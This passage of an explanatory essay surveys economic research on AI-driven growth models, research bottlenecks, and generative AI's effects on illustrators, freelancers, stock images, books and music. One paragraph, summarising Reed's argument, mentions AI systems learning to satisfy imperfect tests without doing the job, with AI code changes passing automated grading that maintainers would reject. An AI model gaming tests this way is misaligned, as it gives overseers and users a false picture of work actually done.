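To measure that later gain, they imagined that machines kept improving after 1950 but took over no new tasks. At least 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. Productivity here means output beyond what additional workers, education and equipment account for. Machines would have done the tasks they already did in 1950 almost for free, while people did everything else at nearly the same speed as before.

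The 87% figure is rough. Jones and Tonetti assumed an elasticity of 0.3. At 0.1 the loss falls to 57%, and at 0.5 it rises to 134%, which means that productivity would have fallen. The result depends even more on ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half the estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. Their results support the general claim that spreading machines to new tasks has been important, but the exact share is too uncertain to rely on.

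They have better evidence that the elasticity is below 1. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of business income has fallen from around 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a larger share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then extended the model into the future. In the model, new ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks, including research tasks, and so help produce more ideas. The idea production function, which relates research to new ideas, uses the same pessimistic assumption that ideas are getting harder to find. They simulated two speeds of automation. In the slower one, AI continues the historical pattern in private business. In the faster one, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as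 they have in the computer industry.

At the slower speed, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. At the faster speed, growth begins at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Even this explosion takes about 40 years. In slides from May, Jones showed newer simulations in which growth at the faster speed reaches 13% by 2040.

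For each speed, Jones and Tonetti also tried different assumptions about the last tasks. If machines eventually do everything, all income goes to the owners of machines and growth explodes, much as in Restrepo's economy. If people permanently keep 3% of tasks, the owners' share of income falls to zero, and growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, about 0.5% a year. Yet at the slower speed, the paths of growth and income look the same in both cases for 75 years, so we can't tell from today's growth figures whether AI will eventually replace people completely.

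Small differences in the assumptions also have large effects in the long run. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback from automation to ideas and back in one number, Φ. If Φ exceeds 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1 and machines gradually take over nearly every task, growth eventually settles at

Long-run growth = Φ × (population growth)/(1 − Φ)

They set population growth at 1% a year. At the slower speed, Φ is 0.95, so even this apparently cautious simulation eventually reaches growth of 19% a year, though very slowly. If Φ were 0.90, the eventual rate would be 9%. No historical data are precise enough to show whether Φ is 0.90 or 0.95.

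Jones set out the argument for a wider audience in "A.I. and Our Economic Future" (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026). He accepts that AI may be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and that automating intelligence could speed up growth. But electricity, antibiotics and the internet never moved American growth far from 2% a year, perhaps because each was needed just to maintain that rate. In one of his illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of all inputs, but output rises by only 19%, according to Conversable Economist, which is written by the journal's managing editor.

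The 19% figure is a one-time increase in output with everything else held fixed, so it leaves out the discoveries that all this cognitive labour would produce. It also assumes the replaced workers stay idle. If they could all move to the remaining work and do it as well as the people already there, output could rise by up to 138% (1.19 × 2 = 2.38). Many could not, at least at first, but the true effect would probably still be much larger than 19%.

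### What the critics dispute

The calculation also depends on an elasticity, *e*, that economists don't know well. Jones's figure of 19% implies *e* = 0.2, while his claim that free software would make the economy 2% larger implies 0.5. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 mainly because a review of many studies found that value for substitution between capital and labour. Some recent estimates are between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity for tasks must be lower than these estimates, because they also reflect firms' ability to automate more tasks.

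Other economists use higher values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes 0.61 and reports that similar models use 0.5 to 0.67. If AI made 90% of tasks free, output would rise 2.7-fold at 0.3 and 37-fold at 0.61. Research may differ from the rest of the economy. The same paper notes that some estimates treat computing power and researchers' labour as substitutes, while others allow no substitution between them. Economists therefore can't yet say how much the human part of research would limit the AI part.

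The blog Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Its author expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers around the end of this decade, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti name tasks that people may keep for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects AI to overtake people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth. The blogger argues that AI systems began to transfer learning across tasks about a decade ago, too recently for the change to show up in data that end between 2017 and 2023.

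The blogger is right about what replacement depends on. If energy becomes the weak link, output may still be limited, but a shortage of electricity won't keep scientists in work. The elasticity would still affect growth because it determines how much an energy shortage matters. But the blog is wrong to attribute Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the elasticity. His two simulations use the same elasticity, yet growth approaches 10% by 2040 in the faster one and reaches only 2.5% by 2075 in the slower one. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, and robots that could do most physical work by 2030 would settle it in the blogger's favour.

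Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes several objections to an earlier draft of the paper, the best being that inventors can choose what to work on. In the paper's model, each new idea improves machines at every automatable task, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to concentrate on the bottleneck. If checking proofs holds up mathematics, people will build better proof checkers. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports this with a model in which AI learns tasks from data. In that model, when tasks substitute poorly for one another, more capital goes to the tasks with little data, and automation keeps advancing.

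Coey also points out that AI may change the numbers that Jones and Tonetti took from the past. If it helps scientists combine earlier work and choose better projects, the rate at which ideas get harder to find may slow. He adds that the model does not separately account for AI that improves AI, or for digital workers whose number can grow much faster than the human population. Digital workers would reduce the labour shortage in work they can do, but adding more of them would not help with tasks that require hands or that the law reserves for a person.

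AI may also get around a bottleneck by reorganising the work. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing an old task, as when farmers moved from tilling by hand to using an ox and then a tractor. But their list of tasks is fixed, so the results depend on how one describes the work. For example, a simulation that makes an experiment unnecessary eliminates the task if it is described as "run the experiment", but only speeds it up if it is described as "find out whether the compound works".

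Whether AI replaces people may depend as much on how tasks are connected as on the individual tasks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the steps on either side. One plausible reason is that handing work back and forth takes time. A laboratory might let AI check an intermediate result, even if a person would check it slightly better, because waiting for the person would delay every later step. People could then lose tasks at which they still outperform AI. But this can happen only where the laboratory is free to drop the human step, and it usually isn't free to drop a safety committee's review.

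We can use Jones and Tonetti's model to estimate how long the tasks left to people will hold back growth, given an elasticity and a pace of automation. We can't use it to predict which tasks those will be, because Jones and Tonetti had to assume how well machines will do the last of them. The model also can't represent mathematics becoming fully automated decades before medicine, because it treats ideas as made from the same goods that the rest of the economy produces, so a single process of automation covers all work, including every field of research. We therefore need to study research itself to find out what will slow it down.

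### Bottlenecks in research

In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

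The weak-link argument predicts this, but a longer backlog doesn't mean that less research gets done. Scientists who work 42 hours a week and put all seven saved hours into their remaining tasks could finish 20% more projects and still fall further behind, because they would be thinking of new hypotheses even faster. They could also drop the least promising hypotheses. The scientists estimated their own time savings, and Google, which sells AI, was one of the organisations behind the survey. But a company trying to advertise its products would be unlikely to emphasise the backlog. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, also calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

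Drug development shows how long validation can take. Researchers found rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, with the help of AI. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in the drug's Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Suppose a drug needs four years of discovery and eight years of trials and approval. An AI that made discovery instantaneous would shorten the total from twelve years to eight. With more patients and clinics, companies could test ten times as many drugs at once, but each drug would still take eight years.

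A slow trial limits how fast AI can make discoveries, but it doesn't necessarily stop AI from replacing human researchers. Doctors have to wait to see whether patients' lungs get worse, and an AI could wait too. If AI designed the drug, planned the trial and analysed the results, people might be needed mainly as patients and as the officials who approve the drug. Medical progress would still be slow, but few people would be making discoveries. Whether a bottleneck prevents replacement therefore depends on whether it requires a human researcher or only time.

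Some of the hardest tasks for AI require a researcher's judgment. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is a reliable test of success, as there is for a computer-checked proof. Most of the open problems that AI solved in 2026 were verifiable, since mathematicians had already stated them precisely. Deciding which question deserves ten years of work is open-ended, because experts may disagree about the answer even after those ten years. Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects.

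In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that the gap exists because AI gets good at what it can practise, and practice requires a reliable signal of success. The internet is full of working code, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Simulated practice can also fail, because an AI trained to score well on an imperfect test may learn to satisfy the test without doing the job. Even in programming, Reed reports, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic grading on one well-known benchmark.

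Reed's argument is strongest for work whose success depends on how other people respond, such as running a company. In science, experiments and observations often provide feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, though it may take years to arrive. Open-ended tasks can also become easier to verify. For example, an AI can practise on records of which software changes maintainers accepted, and funders hold similar records of the projects they chose and their outcomes. Reed expects AI companies to obtain such data only by deploying their systems throughout the economy and persuading customers to share the results. In that case, AI would learn the open-ended parts of research largely by working with scientists, whose corrections would provide much of the practice it lacks.

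## What AI does to the market for creative work

Art has fewer bottlenecks than research. A cover illustration needs no laboratory, clinical trial or safety committee, and an art director can judge it in seconds. Economists have therefore been able to measure AI's effect on paid creative work within months of each new tool's release.

### Less labour per work, more works

AI changes the demand for artists in two opposing ways. It reduces the human labour in each work, and it makes works cheaper, so people buy more of them. The result depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, *d*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. (The elasticity of substitution is a different number.)

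Suppose AI cuts the labour in each illustration by 60% and halves the price. Buyers then order 2^*d* times as many illustrations, each containing 40% of the old labour:

Human work, as a share of its old level = 0.4 × 2^*d*

If *d* is 1, buyers order twice as many illustrations and human work falls to 80% of its old level. If *d* is 1.5, they order 2.83 times as many and human work rises to about 113% of its old level. Human work stays the same when *d* is about 1.32.

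When AI does nearly all the work, more sales are unlikely to make up for the work people lose. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer in Bangladesh interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI can now make one in at most 15 minutes. Three eight-hour days is 96 times as long as 15 minutes, so businesses would have to order 96 times as many logos to keep the same number of designers busy, and most businesses need only one.

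The best evidence for the optimistic case is *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023), which studied Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers commission artists. In October 2022, hackers stole and released an image generator belonging to NovelAI, a company whose model drew only anime-style pictures. Artists in China had previously had almost no access to such tools. The study used a method called difference-in-differences. It subtracted the change in the market for wallpapers, which AI hardly affected because the model was unlikely to draw them well, from the change in the market for anime character portraits.

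By February 2023, the average price of a portrait had fallen by about 47% relative to wallpapers, orders had more than tripled, and total spending had risen by about 76%. (The paper gives 64%, 121% and 56%, but those are differences in logarithms.) The implied elasticity is about 1.9. With that many more orders, artists worked more in total unless they cut the time spent on each one by more than 70%. Artists who had joined the site before the leak won 97% of the completed orders.

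The study covers one affected market over about five months, and most of the growth came from cheap personal orders. The average price probably fell partly because these customers wanted simpler pictures. If so, the 1.9 figure overstates how strongly buyers respond to a price cut. Zhang and his colleagues suggest that customers still needed artists because the AI couldn't make small changes on request. Newer models can make such changes, so the same experiment might turn out worse for artists today.

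### How a narrow AI displaces an illustrator

NovelAI's model had a less welcome effect on Pixiv, the largest site for sharing anime and manga art. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares the site's illustrators with its comic artists, who faced less competition from AI because the model couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel. In November 2022, AI produced about 22% of new illustrations on the site but only 4% of new comics.

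On Pixiv, illustrators who didn't use AI reduced their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists. Those who linked to a commercial site, such as one selling subscriptions to their work, reduced them by 14.3%. Illustrators who drew the characters that AI users favoured cut back most. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often. Pictures on Pixiv were already free, so AI mainly added competition for viewers' attention, whereas on Mihuashi cheaper pictures had attracted more paying customers.

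A model that draws only anime and can't manage a comic has a smaller creative range than many individual illustrators, and a tiny fraction of humanity's. It could still displace people who specialise in single anime pictures, because it produces those almost for free. A customer who wants one portrait or book cover only has to compare one picture with another. Range matters more to a publisher who needs a thousand covers that don't look alike, and most of all to the development of new styles in a culture. An AI could fall far short of the collective standard and still put many illustrators out of work.

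### Freelancers

Changes in demand appear early on freelance sites because clients hire for small jobs and can stop at any time. *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs fell 21% relative to posts for jobs that require manual skills. Image generators reduced posts for image work by 17%. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, the data cover 1.4 million listings up to July 2023, and demand for writing fell most. The jobs that remained in the affected categories were more complex and better paid.

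Other estimates are smaller. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the researchers' summary of their own study of the freelance site Upwork, reports that freelancers whose work was exposed to AI won 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less over the first six to eight months. The effect was the same size for text and image tools. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) mentions a 2023 study that found no effect on image work. The studies measure different things, such as jobs posted or individual freelancers' contracts, and all of them cover early tools, so none gives a good estimate of the effect in 2026.

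AI didn't reduce demand for all freelance work. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted job posts into 116 skill groups and found that, after ChatGPT's release, demand grew only for skills that the AI complemented or didn't affect.

More surprisingly, the best freelancers in the Upwork study lost more contracts and earnings than others in the same occupation. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found a related pattern in 2.26 million Upwork contracts for all kinds of freelance work up to March 2026. In the job categories most exposed to AI, a freelancer's education, experience and reputation became about 7.8% less important for predicting who got hired, relative to a category with no exposure. Price became about 1.1% more important, and demand shifted toward cheaper freelancers.

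This is the reverse of what *Genius on Demand* predicts, since in its model the workers with the most original ability are the last to lose out. A likely reason is that AI brings the work of cheaper freelancers close to that of the best. Even if AI can't match a top illustrator, that illustrator can lose clients to rivals who charge half as much and use AI to improve their work.

### Employment in the creative industries

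The losses among employees are larger, but it is harder to tell how much AI contributed. In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, the economics writer Joseph Politano (2026) calculates that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and television lost over 100,000, nearly a third of its jobs, and written publishing lost over 70,000. Only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 brought comparable losses, and there is no general recession now.

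Politano lists several other causes. Hollywood studios have merged and moved production abroad, audiences have switched to social media, and newspapers and magazines have been cutting jobs for decades. Companies hide their use of AI, partly to avoid public backlash and partly to protect their copyrights. He thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every digital branch of the arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. But social media would produce much the same pattern, because it competes with television more directly than with concerts. AI also probably wasn't the main cause of the earliest losses, since the video generators of 2022 and 2023 couldn't replace a film crew.

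Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, separated AI from some of these causes by comparing artistic occupations that language models could affect greatly with those they could affect less. He found little sign that earnings fell in the more exposed occupations through 2023. Employment in them grew more slowly in some versions of the analysis but not others. This is good evidence against an immediate collapse, but we can infer little from it about 2026. Average earnings can also stay steady while jobs disappear, if the people who leave earned less than those who stay.

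### Stock images

Businesses and journalists buy stock images, ready-made pictures of subjects such as a woman filling up a car, to illustrate their pages. In December 2022, a large stock-image site began to accept AI images as long as artists labelled them. It continued to ban them in some markets, such as images containing brand names, which gave researchers a comparison group. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, reports these effects:

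| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Estimated quality | +10% | +2% |

The sales figures imply that AI images made up about 60% of sales in the markets that allowed them. Buyers bought more because they had more and better images to choose from, not because of lower prices, since the site charged the same price for every image. The quality of images made without AI rose slightly, probably because the weaker artists left.

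The effect on variety is less clear. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same policy, estimated that variety had increased by 28% to 35%. The 2026 analysis adds that AI images cluster in a small part of the range of possible pictures, and that artists who don't use AI have moved into niches. Variety can increase despite this clustering, because even a narrow cluster adds something to a collection that lacked it. But niches may not protect artists for long, since in the earlier analysis some small markets for unusual images went almost completely to AI.

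### Books

New e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month before ChatGPT to over 300,000 a month by late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) reports that detection software found AI text in 30% of sampled titles from 2023, 45% from 2024 and over 60% during 2025.

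In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) judged a book's quality mainly by how many readers had rated it, which is close to measuring popularity. By this measure, average quality fell, but the 200th-best new book in a category each month was better than before. The top 100 were not significantly better or worse.

This combination is what one would expect if AI adds many books that are slightly worse on average. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, and AI raises the number of new books in a category from 1,000 a month to 3,000 while lowering their average quality by 0.3 standard deviations. The 100th-best book improves from 1.28 standard deviations above the old average to 1.53. The best book stays at about 3.1, because the larger number of books offsets the lower average.

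Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books increased consumer surplus, the value that readers get from books beyond what they pay, by 7% in 2025. Their January draft suggested a long-run gain of 25% to 50%, so the estimated benefit depends heavily on the economic model. They also conclude that AI has not displaced authors who were publishing before language models arrived. Those authors now release more books.

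*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring about what authors earn. The researchers ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels, mainly romance, fantasy, thrillers and science fiction, and matched the results to daily sales. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles but earned only 11% of the revenue. But their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

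Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half. This drop exaggerates the effect of AI because the sample includes only books published since January 2023. It therefore had no old titles at the start but many by the end, and old titles usually sell less.

Chakrabarty and colleagues made the comparison fairer by counting each book's sales only up to 90 days after release. Among books with no AI text, 2025 releases earned less per title than 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where revenue per title rose by 35%. AI text arrived last in that genre and was least common there. This pattern is consistent with AI books taking sales from human ones, but it could have other causes, such as more people writing novels without AI.

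The two studies are compatible, because established authors can keep publishing, and even publish more, while each book earns less. Readers benefit from the wider choice, but they don't have more time to read.

### Comparisons without labels

Marketing, price and reputation affect what people buy, so sales figures don't show whether people like AI work as much as human work. Blind comparisons remove these influences. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 judgments of paired passages in which an expert human writer and an AI each imitated the same well-known author.

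When the AI had only instructions and examples, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing favoured the human passages for quality by about eight to one. But 516 other college-educated readers chose the AI's passages in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. These readers agreed with one another little more than chance would predict, whereas those with graduate training agreed moderately well. After the AI was trained further on an author's books, the readers with graduate training also favoured its passages.

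Publishers may care more about the general readers' preference than the experts', since most customers have no training in creative writing. Short passages also favour the AI because they don't test whether it can sustain a plot or a character for 300 pages. Difficulty doing this may be one reason AI-heavy novels still sell less than human ones.

A listening test by Deezer and Ipsos found that 97% of people couldn't identify AI music tracks. O'Brien points out in *Study* that anyone who misjudged even one of three tracks counted as failing. A listener who was right 80% of the time on each track would fail about half the time. Even under that rule, if each answer was a simple choice between human and AI, one in eight people guessing at random would have passed, but only about one in thirty listeners did.

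MIT Media Lab's *What listeners feel vs what they say* describes a more careful experiment, in which 152 people heard calming or energising instrumental music. Professional composers wrote half the tracks, and Suno, an AI music generator, produced the other half. Some listeners saw correct labels, some saw false ones and some saw none. Listeners often preferred the AI music but rated the human music as better at producing the intended feeling. The two researchers, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026), disclose in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* that one of them works for the company that employed the composers.

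### What a label changes

People rate the same work lower when they think an AI made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants read samples of creative writing and were told either that a person had written them or that an AI had written or helped write them. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. Readers apparently found the work less authentic. Raj told PsyPost, in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that because the text stayed the same, the result is not evidence about the quality of AI writing.

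The label also affects how people respond to music. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports that people were less absorbed by human-made music when they believed it came from an AI.

But this preference may be weaker than people think. In the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026), 88% of consumers said they preferred human-made music. Within 60 seconds of listening, they rated an AI song as highly as one with a human label. They were still 15% to 25% less willing to endorse the AI music, perhaps because recommending a song reflects on the person who does it.

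### A premium for human-made work

If some buyers pay more for a work because a person made it, AI can't take that part of the market by improving. Even if a machine wrote better string quartets than all of humanity together, it couldn't supply one written by a human. Whether AI outperforms one person or all of humanity therefore doesn't matter to these buyers.

In 1966 the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described how this works for live performance. Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet today as they did in the 1820s, while factory workers produce far more per hour and earn far more. If pay elsewhere doubles, the quartet must eventually pay its players about twice as much or lose them to other jobs, but it has no more music to sell. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Baumol and Bowen saw this as a chronic financial problem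 for the arts, because an orchestra can make few of the savings that a factory can.

If AI makes most things cheaper, the same reasoning applies to any work whose buyers want human labour. A hand-painted portrait will cost more and more relative to everything else, but people who have become richer may be able to afford it. Restrepo's limit on wages, which is the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, doesn't apply here because computing power can't supply human labour.

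A small number of human works could then earn a large share of the money. For example, if 99 AI songs earn $1 each and one human song earns $100, people make 1% of the music but receive just over half of the income. Something similar happened after streaming made recorded music almost free. Politano describes how musicians came to treat recordings as advertisements for concerts, which supplied a growing share of their income.

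However, the premium for human work has to be large. If an AI illustration costs $5 and an equally good human one costs $200, a buyer must value the human origin at $195 or more to choose the human one. A 6.2% drop in ratings on a questionnaire is very weak evidence that many people would pay that much. The stock-image site offers a better test, because labels there were mandatory and visible and human images cost no more than AI ones. Buyers still chose AI images in large numbers, although many of them only needed a picture for a routine use, such as illustrating an article about petrol prices.

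A premium for human-made work also depends on buyers knowing who made it. None of the 14,419 novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied included a disclosure about AI text. The publisher Hachette cancelled a horror novel in 2026 after an outside analysis found that AI had written much of it. Music Business Worldwide reports that Sony Music asked streaming services to remove more than 135,000 AI songs impersonating its artists. In *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, Makridis argues that if audiences value human-made work, credible proof of origin becomes economically important. Detection software provides some proof, but people who sell AI work as human-made have a strong incentive to get around it.

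Well-known authors may be better protected from AI competition than little-known ones. In a copyright case against Meta, the American judge Vince Chhabria thought AI books were unlikely to take many sales from authors whom readers seek out by name. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) disputes this, arguing that AI can now imitate even distinctive styles to readers' satisfaction. But readers waiting for a favourite author's next novel may not want an imitation, however good. The judge's argument is weaker for new authors, whom readers don't yet know to look for.

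Live performance is the hardest kind of human work to fake, since the audience can see the performers. That fits Politano's finding that in-person entertainment is still adding jobs. An illustrator can sketch in front of customers at a convention, but few people who need a logo or a birthday card will pay to watch someone draw it.

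## Whether AI still depends on human culture

The image generators that took work away from illustrators were trained on illustrators' pictures. Some writers conclude that AI can't replace humanity's collective work because it depends on that work. They argue that if people stopped discovering and creating, AI would soon have nothing new to learn from.

AI's need for human work would prevent it from replacing the people who produce that work only if it kept needing new work from them. Mathematicians still depend on Euclid's work without needing anything new from him. AI might similarly need everything people wrote up to 2026 and nothing they write afterwards.

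### Passing on and inventing

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with writing, print and libraries, which give people access to what others have found out, and with markets, which condense information. The price of copper sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but loses most of the detail. A language model condenses a huge body of text in a similar way, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, calls language models "a new form of information retrieval".

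Their argument relies on a distinction the psychologist Alison Gopnik has long emphasised, between passing ideas on and inventing them. People observe a changing world, form beliefs about it, revise them and set themselves new goals. Cultural technologies spread the resulting ideas, but someone has to invent them first. Language models also need people to rate their answers, which companies pay tens of thousands of workers to do, and they need users who know what to ask.

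Farrell and colleagues accept that a machine could in principle discover truths for itself, because human brains do, but in March 2025 they thought all such systems were very far from human ability. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, May 2026) restates the general position. That position fits a model fairly well if it has only learned to predict text, but less well if it has also learned from practice.

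### Learning from practice

According to *Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero surpassed human knowledge of Go in three days, during which it played 4.9 million games against itself. It had no human games to copy, so it learned which moves to prefer from the result of each game. An earlier version, AlphaGo, trained first on human games and then by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human would play one time in 10,000.

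AI companies train language models in a similar way on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many solutions to a problem, and the program marks each one right or wrong. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the reasoning that led to right answers more likely. People have to supply the problem and the checker, but not a worked solution.

This method needs an occasional success to learn from. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 200 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), but a model with no chance learns nothing. Developers therefore start with a model trained on human text and give it problems that it can sometimes solve. Human culture provides the starting point, but the model can then improve without further human examples. The new algorithm for 3-SAT used human mathematics, but no model could have retrieved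 it from human text because nobody had written it down.

Practice is less useful where no reliable check exists. Zhong and colleagues contrast problems with a defined goal, such as predicting the shape of a protein, with open-ended ones, where progress means finding new things to aim for. No program can tell whether a novel will still matter to readers in twenty years. Developers can train a model on readers' ratings, but then its standard is human taste, and the model needs new ratings whenever taste changes. *AI in Science*, an economics paper with the same title as the survey of scientists, assumes rather than shows that human judgment is indispensable where data are sparse.

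### What AI does to people's ideas

If AI still needs new human ideas in open-ended fields, it could damage its own supply of them by making people's ideas more alike. The best-known early evidence comes from a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports that in their study, people who could see a model's ideas wrote more novel and useful stories, and the least creative writers gained most, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this a social dilemma because each writer gains from using AI while the stories as a whole become less varied.

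*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites an even larger difference found by Moon, Green and Kushlev. Human essays added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's did. Their comparison applies mostly to people who let AI write the whole essay.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, examined how variety depends on the share of people who use AI. They defined variety as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share *x* of people use AI, then:

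Variety = (1 − *x*)²*H* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*M* + *x*²*A*

Suppose the average difference is 1 between two works made without AI, 0.6 between two made with it, and 1.1 between one of each. If 20% of people use AI, variety, meaning the average difference between any two works, rises slightly to 1.016, because works made with AI differ more from the others than the others differ among themselves. If everyone uses AI, variety falls to 0.6.

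In the experiment, people wrote very short stories or explained why the stars might be vanishing one by one. People's explanations included an artist erasing an illusion, a passing cloud and aliens draining the stars' energy. Three sample answers from the AI all involved dark matter. As AI use increased, quality generally rose and variety fell, most steeply when people copied the AI's answer. But when the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final version, their explanations were more varied than those of people working alone, and their stories were only slightly less varied. Using five different models and a range of personas also preserved more variety in most cases. Nguyen and colleagues simulated the levels of AI use by mixing works they had already collected, so they didn't observe how people would choose to use AI.

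People may also try harder to be different when it pays. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two randomised trials in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote advertisements for a camera. They promised some participants a bonus for originality and others one for technical quality. Among those with access to AI, the originality bonus clearly increased variety in the advertisements. The stories were also more varied, but that difference could have been due to chance. Participants with the originality bonus kept using the AI but copied less of its text. On most measures, work written with AI was still more alike than work written without it. People with more experience of AI tended to rely on it more heavily and produced more similar work, so practice with the tools doesn't seem to reduce the similarity.

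### Scientists who use AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, about 311,000 of which used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests they did not form a connected new field.

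Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by turning each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together. They defined the range of a batch as the distance from its centre to its farthest paper. AI papers cluster in subjects with plenty of data, which the researchers think explains much of the narrowing.

The study mostly concerns older forms of AI, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, although the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers. The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Since AI papers were less than 1% of the total, science as a whole may not have lost any range. Its range would narrow if AI papers replaced other research instead of adding to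 it.

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, reach a more favourable result from 1.1 million papers. AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely than others to be in the top tenth for citing unusual combinations of journals, but only 5.0 points more likely to introduce a new phrase that later papers reused. Papers that applied an existing AI tool did best on combinations, while papers that adapted AI to a particular scientific problem did best on new phrases. Ding and colleagues conclude that AI used as a tool mainly helps scientists recombine existing knowledge.

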